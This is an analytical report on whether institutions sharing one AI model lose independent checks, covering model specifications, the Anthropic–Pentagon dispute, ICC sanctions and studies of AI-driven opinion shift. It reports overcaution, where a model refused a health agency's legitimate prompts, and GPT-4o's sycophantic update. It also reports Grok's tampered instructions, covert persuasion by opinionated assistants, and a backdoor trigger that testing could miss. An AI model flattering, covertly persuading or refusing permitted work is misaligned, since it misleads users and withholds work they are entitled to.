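The constitution first affects the model through training. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company uses the constitution at several stages of training, and that Claude uses it to produce synthetic training data, such as invented conversations and rankings of possible answers. Training then makes answers that fit the constitution more likely. The finished model doesn't look up a rule for each question, so its answers usually, but not always, match the constitution.

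Instructions form a second layer. They can come from the model's developer, from the company that builds a product on the model, and from the user, and they may conflict. OpenAI puts its own rules first, the product builder's instructions second and the user's requests third, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*. Anthropic uses much the same order.

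Developers also set limits outside the model. Some run separate safeguards that detect harmful requests, and all the large ones have usage policies that customers agree to by contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how these limits differ between two versions of Claude. On the commercial version, safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, a version for national security agencies, the only such safeguard records risk scores that Anthropic can't see. Anthropic's usage policy for the military is purely a contract, and the company can't enforce it technically or see how the military uses the model.

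In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial version of Anthropic's model, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government to adapt the model to the agency's mission. A default meant for the general public had hindered civil servants' work, and they needed the supplier's help to change it.

A model's published specification may not cover the version that a police force or an army uses. Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialized models don't fully fit Claude's constitution. A commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* worried that a company could publish one specification and secretly follow another for models it uses internally. It may also be unclear who can change a specification. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi accepts that it is too early to make the constitution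 hard to amend, but points out that Anthropic doesn't say who must approve changes.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to handle politics in similar ways. OpenAI asks its models to take an objective point of view by default, describe the significant positions fairly and pursue no agenda of their own. Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. It wants Claude to use neutral terms, give balanced information on contested questions and generally withhold its opinions on divisive issues. Both companies still want a plain answer when the facts are clear. A court that switched from one company's model to the other's would therefore get similar reticence, if both models behaved as intended.

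Anthropic asks Claude to treat the business that deploys it somewhat like a trusted employer. Claude should follow an unexplained instruction if it plausibly has a legitimate reason, but give less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. OpenAI expects its models to follow a product builder's instructions unless they conflict with a higher-priority rule. In Seoul, Colonel Kim refused to clear the flight because nobody would explain its purpose. A model in his place might have refused because of the harm troops could do, or it might have cleared the flight because the army plausibly had a legitimate reason.

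OpenAI and Anthropic both set limits that no customer can remove, including a ban on helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. OpenAI's Model Spec gives each of its other rules a level of authority, which determines who can override it. Anthropic has a short list of absolute prohibitions and otherwise mostly asks Claude to weigh benefits against harms, including the harm of refusing unnecessarily.

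Anthropic and OpenAI differ most on helping people concentrate power. Anthropic prohibits Claude from assisting any attempt to seize extreme and illegitimate societal, military or economic control, even if the attempt comes from Anthropic. In less flagrant cases, it wants Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, remains accountable and is acting openly. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Anthropic worries that AI could make rulers less dependent on people's cooperation, so it wants Claude to refuse to help, as soldiers and officials could. OpenAI covers the subject more briefly, mainly by committing not to let anyone use its models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic life.

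### Four people ask about one protest

Imagine that a march outside a ministry ends with 12 injured officers and 60 arrests. The police call it a riot, while the organizers say that officers charged a peaceful crowd. A judge is deciding bail for one of the marchers, a reporter is writing about the arrests, a benefits officer is deciding whether an arrested claimant had a good reason to miss an appointment, and a police analyst is preparing a briefing. Each asks an AI assistant what happened, and all four assistants run on the same model.

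| Default | Whom it reaches | What an employer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Describe both accounts in neutral terms | All four | Much of it. The police could require their own terminology |
| Offer no opinion on who was to blame | All four | Some of it. The newspaper could ask for a draft editorial that takes a side |
| Treat certain kinds of source as more reliable | All four | Some of it, by supplying documents or naming preferred sources |
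| Resist listing marchers by their political views | Mainly the analyst | Uncertain. A special government version may have different limits |
| Refuse help with an illegitimate seizure of power | All four, though none of them has asked for it | Nothing |

The first two defaults probably do little harm. A judge and a police analyst who both learn that the facts are in dispute are better informed than if they had received only the police account. An employer can also read about these defaults in the specification and decide whether to keep them.

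The choice of sources is a harder problem. If training has left the model with a tendency to put official statements first and treat the organizers' account as a reply, all four people will read the police version first. The developer may never have written this tendency down or even noticed it. The newspaper's editors could tell the assistant to start with witnesses, but only if they realized they needed to.

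### One edit, many users

A single update can change a model that hundreds of millions of people use. In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively agreeable. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but that it released the update because the measured results looked good and users in its trial seemed to like it. OpenAI finished the release on April 25, changed the model's instructions on April 27 to limit the problem, and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

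When this happened, OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against flattering people, but the changed training signals pushed the model away from it. Anyone who had read only the specification would have expected the opposite behavior.

xAI's Grok changed because of edits to its instructions, which take much less work than retraining. In February 2025 users found that somebody had told Grok to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. In May, after the remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, xAI attributed them to another unauthorized change, one that had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's instructions and to set up a team to monitor its answers around the clock.

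In July Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI said the cause was an update, active for 16 hours, that had restored old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI had begun publishing Grok's instructions, so outsiders could also see that it had recently encouraged Grok to make "politically incorrect" claims if they were well supported. Publishing the instructions helped people look for a cause but didn't prevent the posts.

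Both companies' mistakes affected some customers differently from others. xAI said the July fault affected the Grok account on X and not the underlying model. Businesses that build on a model can often keep using a version fixed at a particular date, which protects them from sudden changes until the developer retires it. A court employee with an ordinary ChatGPT account would have received the flattering model, like other users.

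### How far models lean

People who worry about a shared model's politics often worry about a steady lean rather than a sudden change. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and both Democrats and Republicans tended to see a lean. OpenAI's models had about four times the perceived slant of Google's, and xAI's came second, although xAI promotes its models as unbiased. People perceived less slant when the researchers asked the models for a neutral answer.

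The companies' own tests have produced more flattering results. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers, including the many that have nothing to do with politics, showed signs of political bias. It found the most bias when users asked emotionally charged questions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gave six models matched requests from opposing political sides and compared how well each model handled the two. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96%, two Claude models scored 95% and 94%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%.

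These tests measure different things, since people can perceive an accurate answer as slanted and an even-handed model can still be wrong. Anthropic also used a Claude model as the grader for its main results, and models tend to rate similar models more favorably. Still, the variation between companies suggests that slant isn't inevitable and that institutions with different suppliers would get somewhat different answers.

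None of these tests shows whether a court and a newspaper would overlook the same abuse. A model might give balanced answers about immigration policy but summarize immigrants' complaints less carefully than officials' replies. A separate question is whether a model's slant affects its users' opinions.

### Governments that write rules for models

Governments can influence a developer's defaults as customers or as regulators. The United States has mostly used its buying power. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order requiring the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful, including about uncertainty, and politically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

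The White House budget office issued guidance that December and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Agencies must ask suppliers for basic documentation about their models and a way to report answers that break the rules. The order lets suppliers meet the neutrality condition by disclosing information such as their models' instructions and behavior specifications. If a supplier breaks its contract and doesn't fix the problem in time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model.

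Disclosure would help courts and newspapers as well as agencies, since anyone can read a published specification. Critics of the order object that it isn't neutral, because it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models must not favor. A supplier deciding how its model should discuss racial discrimination now has a financial reason to consider what officials will think.

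The order covers executive agencies and allows exceptions for national security systems. It does not cover private newspapers, but it could still affect them if a developer changed its general model to win government contracts. Newspapers using that model would then rely on one partly shaped by the officials they report on. A developer can avoid this by building a separate version for the government. The order is not evidence that any company has changed the model it sells to everyone.

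China directly regulates what AI models can produce. Its rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the state. A 2024 technical document sets out how providers should test for this. They must prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They must also prepare at least 500 questions that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those, so a provider can't pass by making the model refuse everything. A national standard with similar requirements took effect in November 2025.

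All public chatbots in China therefore share some refusals, whichever company built them. The Communist Party already controls the courts and the press through appointments and censorship, and AI rules add to that common influence. The effects may reach other countries when a company there builds on a Chinese model, as Thomson Reuters did with Qwen. In September 2025 the US government's AI testing center reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading official Chinese narratives as the American models it tested. The center was evaluating a rival country's products, and retraining can change such answers, so the result doesn't show how a legal research tool based on Qwen behaves.

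### The order to stop using Claude

A government can also remove a model from its institutions. In late 2025 the US Defense Department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27, 2026, to drop those two as well.

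At 3:47 p.m. that day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with up to six months for departments such as Defense to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from any business with it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, eight other agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the nuclear regulator, ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products, most of them within hours. On March 2, three days after the president's order, the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

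The order also affected how other branches could buy Claude. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), the executive branch's purchasing agency, had made a deal that offered Claude to all three branches. When GSA canceled it, the deal was no longer available to Congress and the courts either, according to Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026). The cancellation may have had little practical effect on them. GSA (2025) had told courts and legislative bodies to order through their own purchasing contracts, and the users listed in Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) were in the executive branch. But an institution that buys AI through a deal negotiated by the executive can lose the deal's terms because of a dispute it has no part in.

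Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on March 26, 27 days after the president's order, and GSA then restored Anthropic's products. On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She left the Defense Department free to choose another supplier. The ruling addresses punishment, so it doesn't guarantee any agency continued access to Claude.

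The second case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, concerned a designation under a different law. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that this left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies. On September 25 the judges ruled two to one for the Pentagon. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided whether to do so by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree.

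The two courts disagreed about how far to trust a supplier's future changes to its model, a question every institution with a shared model faces. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in Washington that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing some national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Government lawyers had raised a similar concern in California about undisclosed guardrails that reflect a company's morality (Parloff, 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*).

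Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model. Nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once it was running on military systems. A copy doesn't change until somebody replaces it, and the department and its cloud providers test each replacement. By the end of the California case, the government was concerned that a new version might be altered before delivery, and it conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

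Testing would probably reveal a general change in what a model refuses, but it might miss a change that depended on a rare trigger, like the one in the data-poisoning experiment by Souly and colleagues. That is a reason for caution about every developer, and a court or a newspaper is far less able to test a new model than the Defense Department is.

The dispute also shows that a government can sometimes withdraw a model without leaving its institutions unable to work. The Pentagon moved most of its classified work to other suppliers within months, and the court that reviewed the president's order did not depend on the agencies that had obeyed it. The order would have been more disruptive if those agencies had used only one model, or if a judge had relied on Claude for the case.

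### The International Criminal Court leaves Microsoft

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Sanctions can make it illegal for American companies to provide services to the person sanctioned, and the court relied on Microsoft. Later that month, Thorne (2025) examined in *Artificial Sanctions* how the sanctions could affect the court's use of AI and digital evidence.

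In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft denied ever stopping or suspending its services to the ICC, but said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Its denial therefore covered services to the court, not Khan's account, and left unclear whether Microsoft or the court decided to disconnect him.

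The International Criminal Court had stopped using Microsoft's software by September 2026, to prepare for possible new sanctions, according to ANP's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). Choosing European suppliers didn't fully protect it. That same month ProcoliX, a Dutch supplier of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court because it too feared American sanctions, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026).

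On October 9 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court as a whole. According to AFP's *US sanctions* (2026), the measures threatened to cripple the court's operations, and the court called them an "assault on the rule of law". *US sanctions against the ICC* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the court and its supporters had six months to respond to an American ultimatum.

On the same day, the US Treasury issued a license that let American technology companies continue to supply and maintain the court's business software. Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026) relayed this from a story in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and Russia is in dispute with the court, which has issued a warrant for President Putin. If the report is right, American companies received permission to keep working for the court a few weeks after a Dutch company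 had left out of fear. The license has no fixed end date, so Washington can presumably revoke it.

A supplier's nationality is therefore only a rough guide to who can make it withdraw. A European company may need American banks, customers or components, so it may drop a client before anyone orders it to. The court could move to another supplier, but it would have to check what that supplier depends on.

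The ICC case is more about email and office software than AI. It involves one international court, not several institutions in one country, and the court was still operating. In an interview for *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026), Thorne suggested that the US administration might see the court as an "institutional pilot". Whatever the administration intends, a government with power over a supplier could put the same pressure on a national court or a newspaper abroad.

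### When every model refuses the same request

Shared rules could also make abuses harder by giving an official fewer chances to find a model that will comply. Suppose an official wants AI help to identify a reporter's confidential sources from illegally obtained phone records. The official can try four models and needs only one to comply. If each model refuses such requests 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one will help is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If all four follow the same rule and fail on the same requests, the chance is 5%.

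The result reverses when an abuse needs several institutions to cooperate. If an unlawful order has to pass through four offices, each using an AI model that refuses 95% of such orders, four independent models will all comply about once in 160,000 cases (0.05⁴), while four copies of one model will all comply once in 20. A shared rule is therefore most useful against someone who needs only one willing assistant and least useful against someone who needs everybody's cooperation.

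In both calculations, the models keep their rules. The Anthropic dispute suggests that keeping them could be hard if the person making the request runs the government. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the safety measures in that deal "safety theater". Anthropic's two restrictions were contract terms, so the episode doesn't show what Claude would have done if a military user had asked it to help with mass surveillance.

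Shared refusals can also obstruct people who expose abuses. A reporter investigating illegal surveillance may need to ask how an agency could identify a source from phone records, which is almost the same question as the official's. A rule strict enough to stop the official every time might also stop the reporter, on every model at once. The developer could tell the model to help journalists, but the official could then claim to be a journalist.

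Overcoming the resistance to martial law in Seoul meant dealing with several people who objected for different reasons. If they had all been copies of one model, a single change to its training or instructions could have removed every refusal.

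## Do people who write with the same assistant come to reason alike?

People in courts, newspapers and ministries can still reject what a shared model writes, but this protects against the model's mistakes only if they keep forming their own judgments while they use it. Experiments show that people who write with the same assistant produce more similar texts, and that a slanted assistant can change their opinions. There is much less evidence on whether sharing an assistant leads judges, reporters or officials to make the same decisions.

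### Wording, arguments and decisions

Suppose a judge, a reporter and a civil servant use the same assistant to write about a man's death in police custody. Their wording would be similar if all three wrote that he "became unresponsive". Their arguments would be similar if all three attributed the death to his heart condition and left out how the officers restrained him. Their decisions would be similar if the judge dismissed the family's claim, the reporter dropped the story and the civil servant closed the complaint.

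Similar wording, similar arguments and similar decisions can each occur without the others. Judges use many of the same stock phrases and still reach opposite verdicts, and two people can describe the death quite differently and both decide not to pursue it. Checks fail together only when their decisions are alike, so similar wording matters mainly as a possible sign that the arguments or decisions are similar too. Similar arguments matter more, because a reader can't act on a fact that every account leaves out.

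### How to measure whether two texts are alike

The simplest measures count shared words. One of them, Rouge-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts and converts its length into a score between 0 and 1. "The minister approved the payment" and "The minister never approved the payment" score 0.91, although they contradict each other.

Other measures use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces to represent a text's meaning. Texts about similar things get similar lists. Researchers often compare two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

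cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

You get a · b by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. Dividing by the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows, keeps the score between −1 and 1. For texts with only two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. They can capture that "car" and "automobile" mean much the same, but you can't tell from a high score whether two texts share a subject, a style or a conclusion.

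Researchers can compare arguments by having a model list each text's key points, then counting how many different points a group of writers made.

### Essays written with one assistant

In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He had 38 experienced writers produce 300 short essays on ten topics. The participants wrote a third alone, a third with GPT-3, and a third with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback.

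The researchers compared the key points of essays on the same topic. The average Rouge-L score was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT, about 8%, was statistically significant. People also made fewer distinct points with InstructGPT. Under one way of grouping similar points, 88% were distinct, compared with 94% when people wrote alone.

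Both models wrote about a third of the text, so AI help alone didn't make the essays alike. The feedback training is a more likely cause. The essays were more alike because each contained some similar text from the model. The text people typed themselves was as varied as before, which suggests their own thinking hadn't converged, at least during a task of about 15 minutes.

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) studied two groups that already write differently. They asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about a favorite food, a public figure and a festival, and to email their boss asking for leave. A randomly chosen subset saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

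The average cosine similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 when both used it. The averages differed by 0.44 standard deviations, an effect size between the conventional benchmarks for small (0.2) and medium (0.5). A program trained to guess a writer's country from the email was right 83% of the time without AI and 60% with it. The AI moved the Indians' writing toward the Americans' more than the reverse. One Indian who wrote alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while another who used the AI's suggestions described lights, sweets and family gatherings.

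The statistical tests treated thousands of pairs of texts as separate evidence, although only 118 people wrote the texts, so the results are less certain than they look. If the results hold, an assistant could also make a court and a newspaper write more alike. But writing about a festival leaves much more room for choice than writing about a case file, where the facts and the law limit what anyone can say.

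How much an AI changes an argument depends partly on what people ask for. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), an AI revising student essays polished the prose but kept the original argument when asked for minimal changes, and added a thesis, counterarguments and rebuttals when asked for better structure. The paper divided the essays into three groups by how well they held together. The groups' average scores ranged from 2.09 to 3.49 before the AI's revisions and from 4.07 to 4.12 afterwards, so by these measures the essays improved as they became more alike.

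An abstract published by We Count, a research project on AI and inclusion, describes four studies in which polishing texts with AI preserved their core content but made their styles more alike. A judge who has an assistant polish a finished judgment therefore probably runs little risk of adopting the assistant's reasoning, but the risk is greater if the judge asks for an outline before deciding what to say.

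### When the assistant takes a side

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) describes an early experiment on opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest saw suggestions from a version of GPT-3 instructed to argue for one side.

People who saw the suggestions were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side. Most hadn't just let it write for them. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words and accepted only 11.5% of sentences whole. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who used the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone (d = 0.22). The negative assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19).

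Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others have since run two experiments with 2,582 participants, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, GPT-3.5 suggested arguments for standardized testing in schools, and people's opinions moved nearly half a point toward supporting it on a five-point scale. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions changed their opinions. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect, so new information can't fully explain the change.

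In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks in advance. GPT-4 then suggested arguments about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved toward the assistant's side, while the control group's didn't change.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for this in *Reactive Writers*. They interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of them writing with an assistant that took a side, and analyzed 1,291 writing sessions. The suggestions often appeared before the writers had worked out what they thought. The writers then judged whether they agreed with the suggestion, and often developed it further, instead of searching their memories for ideas. They still felt in full control because they could always edit the text. When the assistant suggested a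 topic, people were more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly.

In all these experiments, the researchers instructed the assistants to argue for one side and measured opinions only over a short time. A commercial assistant with a milder slant would probably affect each text less, but people may use it every day for years. People can also all move in one direction and disagree as much as before, so a shift in the average isn't the same as convergence. For institutions that check one another, a common shift can do harm even without convergence, because it leaves fewer people who would object.

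### Warnings about the assistant

Williams-Ceci and colleagues also warned some participants, either before or after they wrote, that the assistant was biased. Neither warning reduced the assistant's effect.

Warnings have worked better with chatbots that argue openly. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a model instructed to change their minds. Telling people beforehand that such models can present information selectively reduced the change in their opinions by 48%. Also telling them which side the model would take made no significant difference.

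Since August 2, 2026, European Union law has required providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found that this information alone offers little protection against persuasion. In their experiment with 1,500 British adults, a chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a label identifying it as AI. Nearly everyone had realized it was AI anyway. When the researchers also showed people the chatbot's instructions to persuade them, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

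The kind of influence may matter too. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings about a flattering assistant on 2,610 people. The more explicit warnings made people trust the assistant slightly less but had limited effect on whether its advice influenced them.

The difference may arise because people can argue back at a chatbot, whereas autocomplete offers to finish a thought they already regard as their own. The experiments don't establish this, because they also used different models, topics and warnings. A court can give its judges a general warning without knowing which way its assistant is biased, and Orchinik and Rand's results suggest that this could help when judges put questions to a chatbot. It may help less when judges accept suggestions while drafting.

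### Judges and journalists

Most participants in these experiments were online volunteers or freelance writers. Professionals know more about their subjects, have rules to follow and sign their work, so they may be harder to influence.

Many judges rarely use AI. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a survey sent to a random sample of 502 American federal judges. Of those who answered, 5.4% used AI daily in their judicial work, 17% weekly, and 38.4% never, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). Westlaw's tools were the most commonly used. The startup Learned Hand told Minnesota Lawyer (2026) that the Michigan Supreme Court and state trial courts in ten states were using its assistant for judges.

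The biggest experiment with judges took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built an assistant called JudgeGPT for the country's trial courts and randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups. The first group got JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course.

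Districts with more judges from the first group resolved more cases, about 6.3% more at median exposure, and the rate of appeals fell slightly. A detector classified more of the text in the judges' opinions as AI-generated, but the researchers found little sign of worse writing or greater bias. They didn't report whether the opinions had become more alike, though they could test this because they collected opinions from before and after the judges got JudgeGPT.

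In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, while sympathy had some influence on the judges. The experiment doesn't show whether consulting GPT-4o would have made the judges' decisions more like the model's.

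*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) applied an AI detector to 186,000 articles from 1,500 newspapers and flagged about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated. At The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain AI text. The researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that 96.5% of the authors hadn't disclosed using AI.

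Detectors make mistakes, and the numbers don't show which assistant people used or whether their arguments were alike. But many of the flagged opinion pieces were by prominent public figures, so a politician's article and a columnist's reply could both be written with help from the same model without readers knowing.

| Study | People or texts | Wording or arguments | Opinions or decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
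| Padmakumar and He | 38 writers | More alike with one of two models | Not measured |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 118 people in two countries | More alike | Not measured |
| Jakesch and colleagues | 1,506 people | Moved toward the assistant's side | Moved toward the assistant's side |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | 2,582 people | Moved toward the assistant's side | Moved toward the assistant's side |
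| Mehmood and colleagues | 1,559 judges | Quality and bias only | Speed and appeals only |
| Posner and Saran | 31 judges and one model | Not measured | Judges compared with the model |
| *AI use in American newspapers* | 186,000 articles | Share written with AI | Not measured |

Only the first two of these seven studies measure whether people's texts became more alike, and neither involved judges or officials. None of the three studies of professional work measures whether people converged.

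Evidence on decisions comes from a much simpler task. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked mostly happy or mostly sad and then saw an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time.

Switching that often could make two checks fail together more often without making either less accurate. Suppose a judge and an auditor separately decide whether a payment was lawful. Each is wrong on 10% of cases, independently of the other, so both are wrong on 1%. They then start using an assistant that is also wrong on 10% of cases, independently of them, and each adopts its answer in a third of the cases where they disagree with it. The assistant corrects as many of their mistakes as it causes, so each is still wrong on 10% of cases. But when the assistant is wrong,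 each of them is wrong 40% of the time (0.1 + 0.9/3), and both are wrong 16% of the time. When it is right, both are wrong only 0.4% of the time. Overall, both are now wrong on 2% of cases, twice as many as before.

### Did human forecasters pick up the models' errors?

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro looked for this kind of influence outside the laboratory. Spiro first found that three companies' models made similar errors on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then tested whether the site's human forecasters had begun to make them too.

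The test used 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the forecasters' combined estimate from before that November with the first one from February 2023 onward, and fitted this equation:

change in estimate = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − earlier estimate) + β₂ × (AI forecast − earlier estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. People usually get closer to the truth as they learn more. The AI forecasts also tended to point toward the truth, so people could move toward them without seeing them. The β₁ term accounts for this, and β₂ measures any further movement toward the AI forecasts.

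Human estimates had moved slightly toward the AI forecasts (a correlation of 0.20), but this could be because people were moving toward the truth. β₂ was 0.023, which Spiro couldn't distinguish from zero. If people had given an event a 40% chance and the models 60%, a β₂ of 0.023 would mean that people moved less than half a percentage point toward the models because of AI. In this example, the margin of error runs from about half a point away from the models to 1.5 points toward them.

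The study was too small to rule out an effect. If the true value of β₂ were 0.023, a study of this size would have only about a 23% chance of detecting it, and Spiro estimates that a study would need about 500 questions. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled and more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' forecasts. The site takes the median of its users' forecasts, which a few people who rely on AI can hardly change.

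The timing is a more serious problem. In February 2023, ChatGPT had been available for only about two months. The AI forecasts came from later models, including GPT-4o, which nobody on the site could have consulted. The result is therefore weak evidence about people who have now used AI for several years.

Spiro also compared people's errors with the models' across five subject areas. Before ChatGPT, people tended to overestimate the same kinds of event as the models later did (a correlation of 0.87). On technology questions, both overestimated the chances by about 25 percentage points. After ChatGPT, the resemblance disappeared (a correlation of −0.28), and people underestimated the chances on technology questions by about 8 points. Spiro suggests that the models learned existing human biases from their training text, and that forecasters may later have corrected for AI's overconfidence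 about technology.

Five subject areas are too few to establish either claim, and one of them had only six questions after the launch. People's errors and the models' errors also depend on the same outcomes, which may have made the two patterns look more alike. But if models reproduce common human biases, they could harm oversight without introducing new errors. A reporter who shares the police's assumptions about a neighborhood might ask an assistant for a second opinion, get the same assumptions back and take them for confirmation.

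### When like cases should be treated alike

Uniform decisions can also be good, since people expect courts and benefits offices to treat like cases alike. Differences between caseworkers in one office don't usually protect a claimant, because only one of them decides the claim. If each caseworker wrongly refuses 10% of valid claims, 10% of valid claimants lose out, whether or not the caseworkers make the same mistakes. Differences between the office and the tribunal matter when a claimant appeals. If everyone who is refused goes to a tribunal that also gets 10% of valid claims wrong, only 1% of valid claims fail at both stages when the tribunal's errors are independent of the office's, but 10% fail at both when the tribunal uses the same assistant and always makes the same mistakes as the office.

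Consistency is therefore valuable among people who decide different cases, but harmful among people who are supposed to catch one another's mistakes. People who check one another usually work in different institutions, but appeal judges review trial judges and editors review reporters within the same one. A court system that gives all its trial judges the same assistant could still have good reason not to give it to its appeal judges.

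Decisions can be consistent and still be wrong. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI models graded written legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models agreed with one another far more than three human graders did, so a court that measured only agreement would have preferred the models. But their grades were a poor substitute for the humans' average.

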